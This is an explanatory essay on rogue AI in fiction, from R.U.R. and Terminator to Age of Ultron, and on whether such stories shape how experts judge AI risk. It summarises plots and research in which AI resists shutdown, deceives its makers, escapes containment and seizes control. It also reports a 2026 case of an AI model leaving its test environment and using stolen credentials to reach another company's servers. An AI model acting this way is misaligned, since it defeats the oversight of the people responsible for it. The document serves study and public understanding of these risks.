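# Rogue AI in fiction and its influence on how experts think about AI risk

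## What it means to say that fiction shapes views of AI risk

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory-made workers rise up and kill nearly everybody, and in the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a peacekeeping program turns on humanity. Commentators often claim that stories like these shape what people fear from real AI systems, and many say the same of the specialists who build such systems or study their dangers. Researchers have tested the claim a good deal on the public but not much on specialists.

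An exchange on British television in 2023 shows how easily the two groups can be conflated. A presenter interviewing a researcher who had just warned that AI might threaten human existence admitted to having "no experience of this", then said, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet." Skynet is the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. *AI threats*, a BBC article on films and AI warnings, reports the exchange without naming the two people or the channel. The warning itself was a single sentence, whose signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted the world to rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. BBC Radio 4's *AI and human extinction* responded by asking whether people should prepare for a "Terminator-style takeover".

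The anecdote shows only that a person without experience of the field used the most familiar picture available, which came from a film. We don't know whether the presenter expected anything like Skynet to happen, and the remark is no evidence of how the researcher had come to worry. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organized the warning, also used a film, Pixar's *WALL-E*, to illustrate "enfeeblement", a condition in which people depend completely on machines. The people citing this film did know the field, but they may have identified the hazard in some other way and picked a well-known cartoon afterwards to explain it.

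### Rogue AI, AI risk and misalignment

The definition of rogue AI at the top of this report is based on intention, but the term can also be defined by potential harm. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large part of humanity. His definition covers a program that obeys a murderous maker's instruction to kill millions. The definition by intention excludes that program because it does what its maker wanted. A software agent that breaks into a server its operators never authorized it to touch, but does little damage, is rogue by intention and may well fall short of Bengio's threshold. The definition by intention works better for comparing film with fact because it applies to both Skynet and a minor break-in.

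Some people object to the word "rogue" altogether. "AI agents don't go rogue. That's something only humans do," wrote a scholar of technology law in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, published in October 2026. The complaint is that headlines about rogue agents make it sound as if the companies could have done nothing. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it is much weaker when "rogue" is defined by the intentions of the people responsible, because calling a system rogue then requires asking what those people wanted and what limits they set.

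AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI systems, including human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science chaired by Bengio, defines risk more formally as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. People's views of the two can change separately. A film, for example, may give its audience a far more vivid idea of how bad a disaster would be without changing how likely they think it is.

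Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended, and it can occur without ill will. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. Sometimes the instruction itself is at fault. In an example from the BBC, a system told to make its answer match a text document might change the document instead.

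Film and research most often differ on whether an AI sets out to kill people or harms them while pursuing another goal. In Bengio's example of the second kind, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because the instructions left "harm" unclear and humans stood in the way of the goal. Films contain both kinds. The BBC contrasts Skynet with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts because their plan to disconnect it endangers the mission. HAL is arguably doing what it was told. Even Skynet is less purely hateful than its reputation suggests, since it starts as a defence system and concludes that mankind is the greatest threat.

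Emilia Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she says that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas actual systems have "no malevolence". Reinhard Karger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence made a similar point in a 2026 interview reported in Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial intelligence"), saying that catastrophe could be a side effect of tasks that people had misjudged. A sceptic who objects that computers cannot hate is therefore responding to the films' version of the risk and has not addressed the researchers' argument.

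### Four things "influence" can mean

Fiction might give specialists ideas, as when a researcher reads about a possibility in a novel and goes on to work on it. It might change how likely they think a danger is. It might also draw their attention to dangers that make good films and away from those that don't, or affect the words and pictures they use to explain their work. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A researcher can take an idea from a story and still think it very improbable, and a lecturer who mentions Skynet in every talk may never have seen the Terminator films.

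Showing that a story supplied an idea requires a dated text or the researcher's own testimony that the story came first. Weaker evidence is easier to find. LSE (2022) summarises interviews with AI researchers and reports that science fiction helps to form their communities and to spread ideas among colleagues and students. One major British AI centre has named two communal areas after the novelists Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took the names as a signal that she ought to read their work. This is good evidence of a shared culture, but it does not trace any research idea to a novel.

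Critics usually have the claim about probability in mind. In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner took the jibe seriously in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argued that history offers very few cases of a new technology threatening everyone, so experts and citizens fall back on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever examples come easily to mind. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but his examples only show people using fiction to explain the risk. For instance, he points out that Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, mentioned *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay warning about the technology. The essay doesn't show whether *Jurassic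 Park* made Hogarth any more worried.

To test the point about probability, researchers need to word their questions carefully and collect people's estimates, preferably both before and after they encounter the story. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest and asked separately what futures they could imagine and what they expected to happen. When they imagined a bad future, many first thought of *The Terminator*. They usually did not treat the films as forecasts, but they thought that milder versions of the problems could be real. Asking only for the first image that came to mind would have made these students seem far more frightened than they were.

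Attention is separate from probability estimates, because a person can hold sensible estimates and still focus on the wrong problem. Ian Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that defence officials who describe war with AI as a world of Terminators may hide its more practical uses, such as data processing and decision support. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, using an open question about what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". If killer machines from films had captured the whole profession's attention, more researchers should have mentioned them. But the question asked for their greatest worry, so the answers cannot show how probable they think their other worries are,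 or where any of the worries came from.

There is plenty of evidence that fiction affects how experts explain AI risk, and some of it shows them avoiding particular stories. Javorsky told Scientific American that in the early days every article about her institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, will not give an interview until the journalist agrees to leave the Terminator out, as Danny Fortson found when he went to see him. Fortson noted the irony that in 2017 Russell had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Future of Life Institute in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen. Russell is plainly willing to use frightening fiction, but he objects to one particular picture of the danger and has worked to replace it with another.

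### Who counts as an expert

Experts are people who build AI systems or study their dangers professionally, such as Russell and Bengio. This excludes Javorsky, who speaks as a campaigner, and the people in Reynolds's article, who are officials. It also excludes scientists known for work in other fields, such as Stephen Hawking. Prospect magazine saw no particular reason to credit his warning that AI could end the human race, since he was not an expert in AI. Experts disagree about the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

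Most studies of fiction and AI leave out experts, sometimes on purpose. Vicsek and Pinter excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone working in information technology, because they wanted lay views. One small survey suggests that findings about lay people may not carry over to experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among the self-described experts nobody raised it and 20% lowered it.

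The event centred on a non-fiction book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience had chosen to come, so it does not measure the effect of a film. It does show newcomers and experts responding in opposite directions to the same two hours of persuasion. It does not show that experts are harder to influence in general. If the LSE interviews are a guide, many researchers have read science fiction for years, and that could have affected them more than it affects the average filmgoer, even if a single evening does nothing.

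### What changed in 2026

Sounding like a film is no longer enough reason to dismiss a worry about AI as fanciful, though the evidence so far does not make Skynet likely. When the BBC asked the investor Nathan Benaich about Skynet in 2023, he replied that science fiction reveals more about its creators and our culture than about technology. That reply became less convincing in 2026, when developers reported that AI agents had acted outside their authorization. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

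The incidents also complicate research, because someone who mentions Skynet to an interviewer after July 2026 may be thinking of the news. Vicsek and Pinter finished their interviews in February 2025 and the Harvard survey dates from March 2026, so neither is affected. Later studies will have to separate the effect of the films from that of the news.

### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the four claims, and each has limitations. In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a passage. A text that openly warned of AI's dangers changed their perceptions substantially within one session, so views of AI can shift quickly. But the text was not a story, and one session is too short to test whether the change lasted. The last row of the table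 concerns language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, including fiction.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The stories themselves | Which plots and machines audiences have met | What anybody came to believe |
| Researchers' writings | That a researcher cited, used or rejected a story, and when | Influence that the writer did not notice or did not admit |
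| Interviews | How researchers remember fiction entering their work and talk | Whether the memory is accurate, or how common the experience is |
| Surveys | Whether opinions and viewing habits go together in a large group | Which of the two caused the other |
| Experiments | That a particular text or film changed opinions | Whether the change lasts, or whether experts would respond as lay volunteers do |
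| Policy cases | That officials or campaigners invoked a film while making or urging a decision | That the decision would have gone differently without the film |
| Tests on language models | Whether stories of rogue AI in the training text alter a model's behaviour | Anything about what human beings think |

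## The recurring plots, and what counts of films and books show

The oldest known story about artificial servants does not involve a rebellion. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants who can think and speak serve the god Hephaestus faithfully. Medieval rumour had it that scholars such as Roger Bacon had made a bronze head that could answer any question, and those stories ended with mishaps and the destruction of the head. Both examples come from the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarises the AI narratives project that the Society ran in 2017 and 2018 with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More than 150 people came to the project's four workshops, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The report is a well-informed account of the stories that English speakers know best, but it is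 a summary of discussions and is not presented as a systematic review.

### Five plots

The best-known stories of rogue AI follow a handful of plots, which differ mainly in what causes the danger. Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is the model for the servants' revolt. A company on a remote island makes workers out of artificial living matter and sells them worldwide, first as labourers and later as soldiers. At the request of a visitor who pities the robots, one of the company's scientists secretly makes some of them more human, and the robots rise up. They spare only one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. The visitor has burned the formula, so nobody can make more robots, but the play ends hopefully, with two robots falling in love and the builder sending them out as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek spreads the blame widely. When the managers argue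 about who is responsible, one says that customer demand controlled the output.

In the plot that comes closest to misalignment as researchers describe it, a machine meant to keep people safe pursues that goal further than anybody wanted. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer that nobody can reach or switch off. Its designer, Charles Forbin, expects it to prevent war. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, links up with it, and fires a missile when the two governments cut the connection. It then announces that it will rule the world and abolish war, famine and disease. The film ends with the computer in charge and Forbin refusing to accept its rule. *I, Robot* (2004) has much the same plot with a happier ending. VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, decides that people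 are a danger to themselves and uses the company's robots to confine them to their homes, until the heroes destroy it.

Most of the story people usually remember from *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer wakes up and defends itself, comes from the sequel. In the first film, a soldier from the future sums up Skynet's turn against humanity in a few sentences, without mentioning any attempt to switch it off. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war in response. The sequel also adds a maker, an engineer at the company Cyberdyne Systems who has no idea where his work will lead. At the end of the first film, the heroine has destroyed the machine Skynet sent to kill her, but the war is still to come. At the end of the second, the heroes have destroyed Cyberdyne's research and seem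 to have prevented the war.

*Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) reads the first film as raising questions about military uses of AI. That seems fair, since Skynet could do little harm if people had not connected it to weapons. Some researchers also expect capable AI systems to resist being switched off, but for a different reason. They argue that systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on, because a system cannot achieve much once it is off. This argument, called instrumental convergence, applies equally to a machine that never becomes conscious or feels afraid.

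In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 is supposed to give the crew accurate information but also has to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and it kills four of the five people on board before the survivor shuts it down. The film only hints at the conflict between HAL's orders. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year explains it, and in the sequel *2010* (1984) HAL's designer blames the officials who told it to lie. Someone who has seen only the first film could easily conclude that HAL simply went mad.

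*Ex Machina* (2014) is about a captive that manipulates its way out. Nathan Bateman, the head of a search-engine company, builds a robot called Ava in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter, and invites a young employee, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb that she is fond of him and in danger, so he reprograms the locks. She and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves by helicopter with Caleb trapped in the house. Nathan had intended the test to show whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, so her deceit is partly his design. He also abuses the female robots he makes, and for that reason some scholars treat Ava as a "feminist robot" who wins her independence from him. The review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* covers their studies. Any human prisoner would have the same reason to escape, so it is hard to take the film as a lesson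 about machines in particular.

These plots combine easily. Ultron, for instance, is a guardian that also wakes up and attacks.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov called the fear behind the servants' revolt the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a scientist makes a living creature that kills his family and friends. Asimov preferred to think of robots as engineered products with safety features, and he gave his own robots Three Laws, which he first set out in the story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

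The stories would be dull if the Laws worked, so most of them are about ways the Laws fail. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, applies only weakly. The robot's makers have also strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-preservation, because the robot was expensive. The danger increases as the robot approaches the pool, and at a certain distance the two Laws balance. The robot runs in circles at that distance while the men, who need the selenium to survive, wait. One of them finally walks out into the lethal heat so that the First Law will override the other two. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them, but the lies hurt them more.

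The robots in these two stories go wrong because their rules are too simple for the situations they meet, not because anyone built them to be malicious. In this respect, the stories are much closer to modern worries about misalignment than *R.U.R.* is. Asimov also wrote a calm version of the guardian plot, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which computers that manage the world economy come to read the First Law as a duty to humanity as a whole and quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence. The main character thinks this may be for the best. In the 2004 film, VIKI reasons in nearly the same way but is the villain.

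Some institutions have nevertheless taken the Laws as a starting point for real rules. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, mention robot charters at Chiba University in Japan and in South Korea. They object that the Laws are only a narrative device, and that most of the stories in Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behaviour that nobody could predict from the Laws alone. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, makes the same objection in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to the Laws.

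### What the counts found

Famous stories may not be typical, so several groups of researchers have studied larger samples. Dihal and Stephen Cave surveyed 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
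| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Cave and Dihal link each hope to its fear through the idea of control. In *Colossus*, for example, the government wants dominance over its enemies but loses control of the computer and faces an uprising. A speaker at the first Royal Society workshop presented a separate analysis that drew on a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles. It also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Rogue AI belongs mostly in the last row of the table, and the other three rows show how much else people write about. However, the 300 works include non-fiction, and we can't tell from the four pairs how common each fear is in fiction.

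Cave and Dihal also argue that these hopes and fears can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. They may well be right, but counting films and books can't show whether they affected the people who watched or read them. To find that out, researchers have to ask people, as *Scary Robots* did in its survey of the British public.

Film robots are more loyal than the famous plots suggest. In 2021, researchers catalogued 108 robots from 134 popular films. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners and ten did not. The sample leaned heavily towards recent, English-language films, with fewer than 6% dating from before 1980. The researchers also counted each franchise's robots once, so Skynet's machines carried no more weight than a robot in a little-seen film. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 films and franchises and found that robots tend to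 be either very sociable or violent and destructive, with the sociable ones slightly more common.

Violent AI stories seem to be the ones people remember. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with specialists, including scholars in the arts and humanities, about common stories of AI. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often and HAL next. Frightening machines may be more memorable, or more people may have seen those films. A count of titles can't separate the two explanations because it ignores audience size.

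The largest count concerns the causes of bad behaviour. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), researchers had a language model label 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction in which an AI or robot misbehaved. These were the most frequent reasons for a bad decision:

| Why the machine chose badly | Share |
|---|---|
| It misread its instructions | 14.8% |
| It accepted harm to some for a greater total good | 14.6% |
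| Its goals pulled in different directions | 11.9% |
| It misjudged a risk | 11.3% |
| It reasoned its way to a false conclusion | 5.9% |
| It was protecting itself | 5.1% |

If these figures are roughly right, fictional machines go wrong because they misread instructions nearly three times as often as because they want to protect themselves. The guardian who sacrifices some people for the good of the rest is also common, and HAL's predicament is nearly as common. Critics who say that science fiction teaches people to expect only malice or a will to survive would then be wrong about the books and films, although they could still be right about what audiences take from them. The machines are still often unpleasant. The most frequent labels for how they misbehaved were a lack of empathy, at 18.4%, and deception, at 12.0%.

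The figures warrant some caution because a program assigned the labels, and some of them overlap. For example, "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy" appear as separate reasons, as do "mission priority" and "mission prioritization". The figures also count moments rather than works, with about 17 moments per work on average, so a long series with a blundering robot could count for far more than a short film with a murderous one.

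Evidence about fiction from outside the English-speaking world is thinner. Osawa and colleagues worked with seven specialists (six critics and a writer) from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, who knew both foreign and Japanese works. They chose 115 fictional AI systems and scored each on nine characteristics. A statistical analysis sorted the systems into four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The infrastructure group has little to do with robots. It includes, for example, the AI service that runs over the telephone network in Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*. The team picked the systems partly for their variety, so the study shows the range of fictional AI but not how often each kind appears.

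Japanese stories also tend to give AI a body, but the Royal Society's workshops suggested that the machine is more often a friend or a tool than a servant or slave. Astro Boy, the robot hero of a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968, is friendly, and the giant robot Tetsujin-28 works by remote control, so whoever holds the controls is responsible for what it does. Rebellious machines also appear outside Western fiction. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* lists a Chinese story of 1981, *Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus*, among those in which a robot made to be an ideal woman ends up seeking independence. According to its *AI Narratives*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has continued its work under the name Global AI Narratives, and studies of that kind may eventually show whether the Japanese contrast holds up.

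### Why drama favours bodies, motives and makers

Of the 108 robots in the 2021 catalogue, 74 were humanoid, largely for practical reasons. Film and television makers need something to show, and an actor can play a robot and make viewers care about it. Writers also tend to imagine machines in human jobs, and people tend to treat humans as the standard example of intelligence. Novelists have more freedom. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live inside a system that provides everything they need, and they come to worship it until it breaks down. A film-maker would struggle to put such a machine on screen. Even HAL, which has no body apart from the ship, has a glowing red eye and a gentle voice.

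A plot also needs conflict, which is easier to write if the machine wants something. Stories about a perfect world are hard to write because nothing goes wrong in them, which the Royal Society gives as one reason dark visions of AI are so common. Dihal offers another explanation in a lecture on why intelligent machines provoke such extreme reactions. She argues that the things people hope for from AI require machines with human qualities. A machine that could be a true companion or a resourceful servant would need enough independence to refuse. On this view, a writer who starts from these hopes can write a revolt without making the machine malicious.

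Commercial pressures then keep the same stories in circulation. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, as the director Lana Wachowski has complained, and newspapers short of time and advertising revenue use familiar pictures. By the time of the Royal Society's workshops, the *Terminator* series had been running for more than thirty years and its robot was the usual illustration for British articles about AI safety.

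Drama also favours a single maker, who can argue with the machine, regret building it and perhaps die at its hands. The idea of the lone scientist is much older than AI. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in films, traces it back to medieval alchemists and their secret experiments. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues measured how often it appears in films about AI. Of 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020, 142 featured AI. Of those, 86 showed or mentioned its makers, 116 in all, or between one and two per film. Of the 116 makers, 107 were male. The team classed 38 makers as geniuses, all but one of them male. The team's main example is Tony Stark, the inventor in the *Avengers* films, who designed a circuit board at the age of four and solves time travel in one night.

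The lone genius is far from universal, though. In 32 of the 86 films a corporation makes the AI, and in ten of those 32 no individual scientist is in charge of it. Nathan in *Ex Machina* is both a solitary inventor and a chief executive, and he trains Ava on data his company collected illegally. In ten of the 86 films the AI comes from the military. The 56 films with AI outside this group do not clearly show or mention anybody who made it, which fits the complaint about "invisible programmers" from the specialists interviewed about AI stories.

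## Age of Ultron and what specialists said about it

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* spends more time than most films about rogue AI on how people come to build a dangerous machine, which makes it fairly easy to compare the characters' decisions with what safety researchers recommend. Joss Whedon wrote and directed the film, which opened in the United States on 1 May 2015 and took more than $1.4 billion worldwide. Several famous people had recently warned the public about AI, and magazines and websites asked scientists whether anything like Ultron could happen. With this attention and such a large audience, the film had a good chance of changing what experts think about AI risk, if any single film could.

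### How Stark and Banner build it

The inventor Tony Stark fears that the aliens who attacked New York in the previous film will return. When the Avengers raid an enemy base to recover a sceptre, Wanda Maximoff, who can enter people's minds, gives Stark a vision of his friends lying dead. She then lets him take the sceptre, hoping that his fear will make him build something that ruins him. This part of the story is believable because the threat is real. Safety researchers often worry about developers who cut corners because they think delay would be more dangerous.

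Stark finds an artificial intelligence inside the sceptre's gem, far more complex than J.A.R.V.I.S., the assistant that runs his house and his armour. He has long wanted to build Ultron, a defence program to protect the whole planet, and he persuades the physicist Bruce Banner to help him finish it with the gem's intelligence. Neither of them knows how the gem works, and the developers of real large neural networks cannot fully explain how their systems work either. It is harder to excuse Stark for going from a household assistant to a planetary defence system in one step. The Motion Picture Association's *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?*, published shortly before the film came out, describes a more careful approach that the AI scientist Steve Omohundro favours. Developers would start with a simple AI whose behaviour they could prove predictable, use it to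 build a slightly more capable one, and continue in small increments.

He also hides the project from the other Avengers. Thor is about to take the sceptre home, and Stark tells Banner they have no time for a debate. Contributors to the fan site TV Tropes point out in his defence that none of the others is an expert on AI and that his earlier AI programs caused no trouble. That defence is weak, because people who know nothing about programming can still ask what a system will connect to and who will be watching when it starts, and Stark's earlier programs did not have an alien mind in them.

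After three days of failed attempts, Stark and Banner leave J.A.R.V.I.S. to carry on and go upstairs to a party, so nobody is watching when it succeeds. Ultron wakes up, attacks J.A.R.V.I.S., and soon afterwards walks into the party in a body made of spare Iron Man parts. In *Building Ultron*, a blog post published two days after the film's American release, the neuroscientist Dwayne Godwin (2015) suggested guarding against this kind of event with isolated computers, slower processors, and limits on an AI's power, its connections and its access to manufacturing. Stark runs his first full test by accident, with everything connected, in a laboratory that has internet access and a supply of robots. Godwin doubted, however, that any container would hold a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, so better precautions might not have saved Stark.

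Some reviewers complained that Ultron turns against humanity too quickly. A post on the blog Opus defended the speed by quoting a 2013 article in which researchers described how an AI might develop fast and hide what it was doing, but the blogger admitted that the scene was "rather unbelievable". Rapid progress is a serious hypothesis. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI would most likely go from human level to superintelligence faster than it had reached human level. But the hypothesis doesn't require a moment of awakening, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to wake up with a complete personality and a grudge against its maker.

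### What Ultron wants

Stark wants peace, and Ultron treats this as an order. In its first speech, it tells the Avengers that the only path to peace is their extinction, and they later learn that it plans to kill everyone. The computer scientist Peter McOwan (2015) called this "brittle logic combined with indifference to life" in The Conversation article *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us*. He thought it had little in common with the AI of the day, which could already handle uncertainty mathematically and existed to provide useful services.

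Handling uncertainty well doesn't help much if the goal is wrong, because a system that reasons well will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Daniel Dewey, one of the researchers quoted on Opus, argued that most goals, pursued hard enough, are incompatible with human existence. A machine with a large engineering project might take the Earth apart to make solar panels, and disregard people as builders disregard an ant colony. If the makers of a peacekeeping program defined peace as the absence of conflict and forgot to require that people survive, killing everybody would satisfy the definition.

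Whedon told Empire that Ultron is "not a creature of logic" but "genuinely disturbed" (de Semlyen, *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*). In remarks that MovieWeb reproduced, he compared the plot to *Frankenstein* and gave the robot's feelings as "I want to kill Daddy." He also mentioned Ray Bradbury's "The Small Assassin", a story about a baby who kills his parents. In an interview that East Idaho News reported, he said he wanted an angry robot and picked the actor James Spader for a voice that could be smooth one moment and furious the next.

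Ultron's contempt, jokes and speeches are dramatic choices, and they make it much less dangerous than it could be, because it keeps telling its enemies what it thinks of them. A system that had merely misunderstood "peace" would have no reason to do that, and might seem helpful until the end. The film presents Ultron as both contemptuous and mistaken about its instructions, so a viewer could reasonably conclude either that careless instructions are dangerous or that intelligent machines go mad.

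### Escape and defeat

Ultron loses its first body at the party but escapes through the internet. It takes over an enemy base, builds a stronger body and an army of drones it controls, and goes looking for vibranium, a rare metal. Most of this matches what researchers worry about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the ease of copying software among the advantages an AI would have over a human brain. Factories and materials are useful for almost any goal, so Ultron's search for them fits instrumental convergence.

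McOwan doubted that machines could combine in this way. He argued that real systems use different programming languages and store data differently, so they would not start working together "without a lot more help from us". His argument is a good reply to the fear that supermarket tills and smart fridges will combine against people, but a poor one to the film, in which one program breaks into other computers. Stolen credentials were enough for an OpenAI model to get into Hugging Face's servers.

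The Avengers learn of the extinction plan because Wanda reads Ultron's mind. Real developers have no such ability, and Godwin expected that people would be unable to understand a superintelligence's motives. Stark and Banner then repeat their experiment without the whole team's agreement. They put J.A.R.V.I.S., which has survived by hiding on the internet, into a body that Ultron had intended for itself. This creates the Vision, who turns out to be good. The closest the film comes to a safety test is when he lifts Thor's hammer, which only the worthy can do.

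The Vision cuts Ultron off from the internet, which leaves it with only the bodies it has brought to the final battle. Ultron has raised a city into the sky and plans to drop it, but the heroes break up the falling rock and destroy the drones. Godwin thought the plan crude because a real rogue AI could wait for decades and nudge people towards disaster, "no dramatic boss fights needed". He saw more promise in the Vision. J.A.R.V.I.S. had learned its ethics over years alongside people, and Godwin suggested that bringing an AI up well might do more than any set of built-in laws. The film supports him only weakly, because Stark used the same gem to create both the murderous Ultron and the heroic Vision, and couldn't have known beforehand how either would turn out.

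Ultron first appeared in the comics in 1968. In that version, the scientist Hank Pym bases a robot on his own brain patterns, without an alien gem, and it rebels, makes him forget that it exists and rebuilds itself several times. Godwin preferred this version, which he found more prescient because the AI escapes control by rapidly improving itself. He is right about the AI, but the film handles the people better, since Stark has an understandable reason to hurry, a partner who goes along with him and colleagues who would have objected.

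### The debate in 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out while Whedon was making the film. It argued that people might be unable to control an AI much more capable than themselves. Later in 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"* quotes his warning alongside a similar one from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

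In early January 2015, Musk attended a conference on the future of AI held by the Future of Life Institute in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed on 11 January, and its signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Four days later Musk promised $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

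The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is calm in tone. It mentions the possible end of disease and poverty, calls for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and never uses the word "extinction". The trade magazine CIO still presented it as a response to AI "developing beyond human control", in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed although they were public sceptics about the danger, so a signature isn't evidence that somebody expected a machine to turn on humanity.

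The first grants went to 37 research teams that summer, in the week when another *Terminator* film opened. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". This was an early version of the argument that films misdirect attention. The press report that quotes him, which the Oxford Martin School reproduced as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), evokes the same scenario in its title.

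### What scientists wrote about the film

The two pieces that discuss Ultron and AI risk most directly are by neuroscientists, who are not AI experts in the sense used here. One is Godwin's post for BrainFacts, a site run by the Society for Neuroscience. The other, Zehr's (2015) *‘Avengers: Age of Ultron’ and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in Discover on the day of the film's American release. Zehr asked how fictional the film's conflict was, and pointed to a DeepMind program that had learned to play video games, more than half of them at better than human level. The program learned each game from scratch, but Zehr believed that it could use what it had learned in one game to master another, and that this mattered for the possibility of an AI going rogue. It was therefore weaker evidence than he thought. He also quoted the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, and ended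 by recommending less capable machines that depend on human partners.

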